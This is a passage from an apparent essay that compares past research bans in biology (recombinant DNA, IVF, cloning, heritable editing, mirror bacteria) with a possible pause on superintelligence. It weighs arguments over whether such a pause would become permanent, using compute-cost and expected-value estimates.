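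| Cambridge's halt (1976) | No | Yes, the city council | Yes | Lifted in 1977 |
| US funding of IVF research (1975) | Yes | Not after 1980 | Yes | Lifted in 1993 |
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain (conditional from 2008) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a few families | Lifted in 2015 |
| Human cloning, California (1997) | Partly | Yes, the legislature | Very little | Made permanent in 2002 |
| Heritable editing, scientists' pause (2015) | Only for safety | No | Some | Still in place |
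| Heritable editing, US spending clause (2015) | None stated | Congress, every year | Some | Still in place |
| Mirror bacteria (2024) | Partly | No | Very little | Still in place |

Having a precise condition for lifting a ban seems to matter least. Nobody at Asilomar could say what level of risk was acceptable, and Cambridge had no stated standard, but both reached decisions. The IVF rule was clear, but it lasted eighteen years.

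Demand seems to matter more, since all four of the lifted bans held back something that a determined group wanted. It also helps to have a body assigned to review the evidence. Without one, a ban can continue simply because nobody gets round to ending it. Congress could drop its spending clause in any year, but it has no report to read and no deadline for considering the question, and most members gain nothing by raising it.

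Demand has a drawback as a safeguard, though. The researchers who ended the 1974 pause were those who most wanted to get back to work. They were right about the danger, but someone who fears superintelligence would not want the AI companies to vote on when to resume.

### Whether a pause on superintelligence would end

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher who co-founded AI Impacts, thinks there is little risk that a halt to AI development would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want her to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as good as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also finds it odd to trust ourselves with the decision but not the people who come after us. The opposing view seems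 so strange to her that she says she may be missing something.

wolajacy, whose fear that a pause might become "never" was mentioned earlier, offers a mechanism. On this account two things drive AI forward, cheaper computing and growing investment. Investment works quickly but depends on momentum, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would stop the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which hardly anyone funds the field. After that, only the slow fall in the price of computing would be left.

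The earlier bans mostly support Grace, at least where people badly wanted the product. Nobody wants cloned children or mirror bacteria nearly as much as companies, armies and patients would want a superintelligence that worked. The bans that held despite real demand lasted one or two decades, which is a long time for a patient to wait but probably shorter than what Grace means by "extremely long". No modern research ban is old enough to show whether one could last for centuries.

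But she assumes that a ban will be lifted if people want what it prohibits. American families who want mitochondrial donation have not been able to remove the one clause in a spending bill that blocks it. A treaty on superintelligence might require several rival governments to agree before anyone could resume, and each would have reasons to refuse.

The biological cases are much less informative about wolajacy's mechanism. In 1974 recombinant DNA was cheap laboratory work with no industry behind it, so there was no momentum to lose. The pause didn't deter investors either. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, just before the NIH published its rules. AI itself is a better comparison. It went through funding winters in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Money came back both times, though after the second winter it took many years to return in large amounts.

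Even if wolajacy is right about investors, it doesn't quite follow that superintelligence would never be built. Suppose that training one would cost $100 billion today, and that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. After 25 years, or ten halvings, the same training run would cost about $100 million, which a university consortium or a wealthy individual could pay. So falling prices alone would limit the delay to a few decades, unless they stopped falling or the ban stayed in force. wolajacy does say that cheaper computing depends on the general progress of civilisation, and anyone who expects civilisation to falter has a better reason to build superintelligence soon.

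Their disagreement comes down to a probability, and we can work out roughly how high it would have to be. Take the engineer's earlier figures, a 30% chance of disaster if people build now and 5% if they pause for research first. Count never building superintelligence as being just as bad as extinction, which is about as favourable to wolajacy as possible. If *q* is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, pausing is better when

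(1 − *q*) × 0.95 > 0.70,

which means when *q* is below about 26%. (This leaves out the people who would die while waiting.) If a pause would probably be permanent, as wolajacy believes, it is a bad bet on these figures. If Grace is right that the chance is low, it is a good one. And anyone who thinks that life without superintelligence would be much better than extinction could accept a considerably higher *q*.

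We can't tell from these eight cases whether *q* is above or below 26%. Four of the bans ended, but even if the eight were a random sample, the true share of such bans that end could be anywhere between about 16% and 84%. They aren't a random sample, because people remember dramatic bans and forget short ones, and two of the eight concern the same technique. The mirror bacteria warning is also too recent to count for much.

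All eight are also about biology, and five concern human reproduction, where moral feelings are unusually strong. They may therefore be a poor guide to machines, and a ban on AI could easily end sooner than they would suggest. It could also last longer. After 1975, biologists could learn how dangerous their work was by doing a little of it, in weakened bacteria behind airlocks, and then relax the rules one step at a time. If the engineer is right that the first serious error with a superintelligence would be the last, the people deciding whether to lift an AI ban could not learn this way and would have good reason to wait longer than the NIH did.
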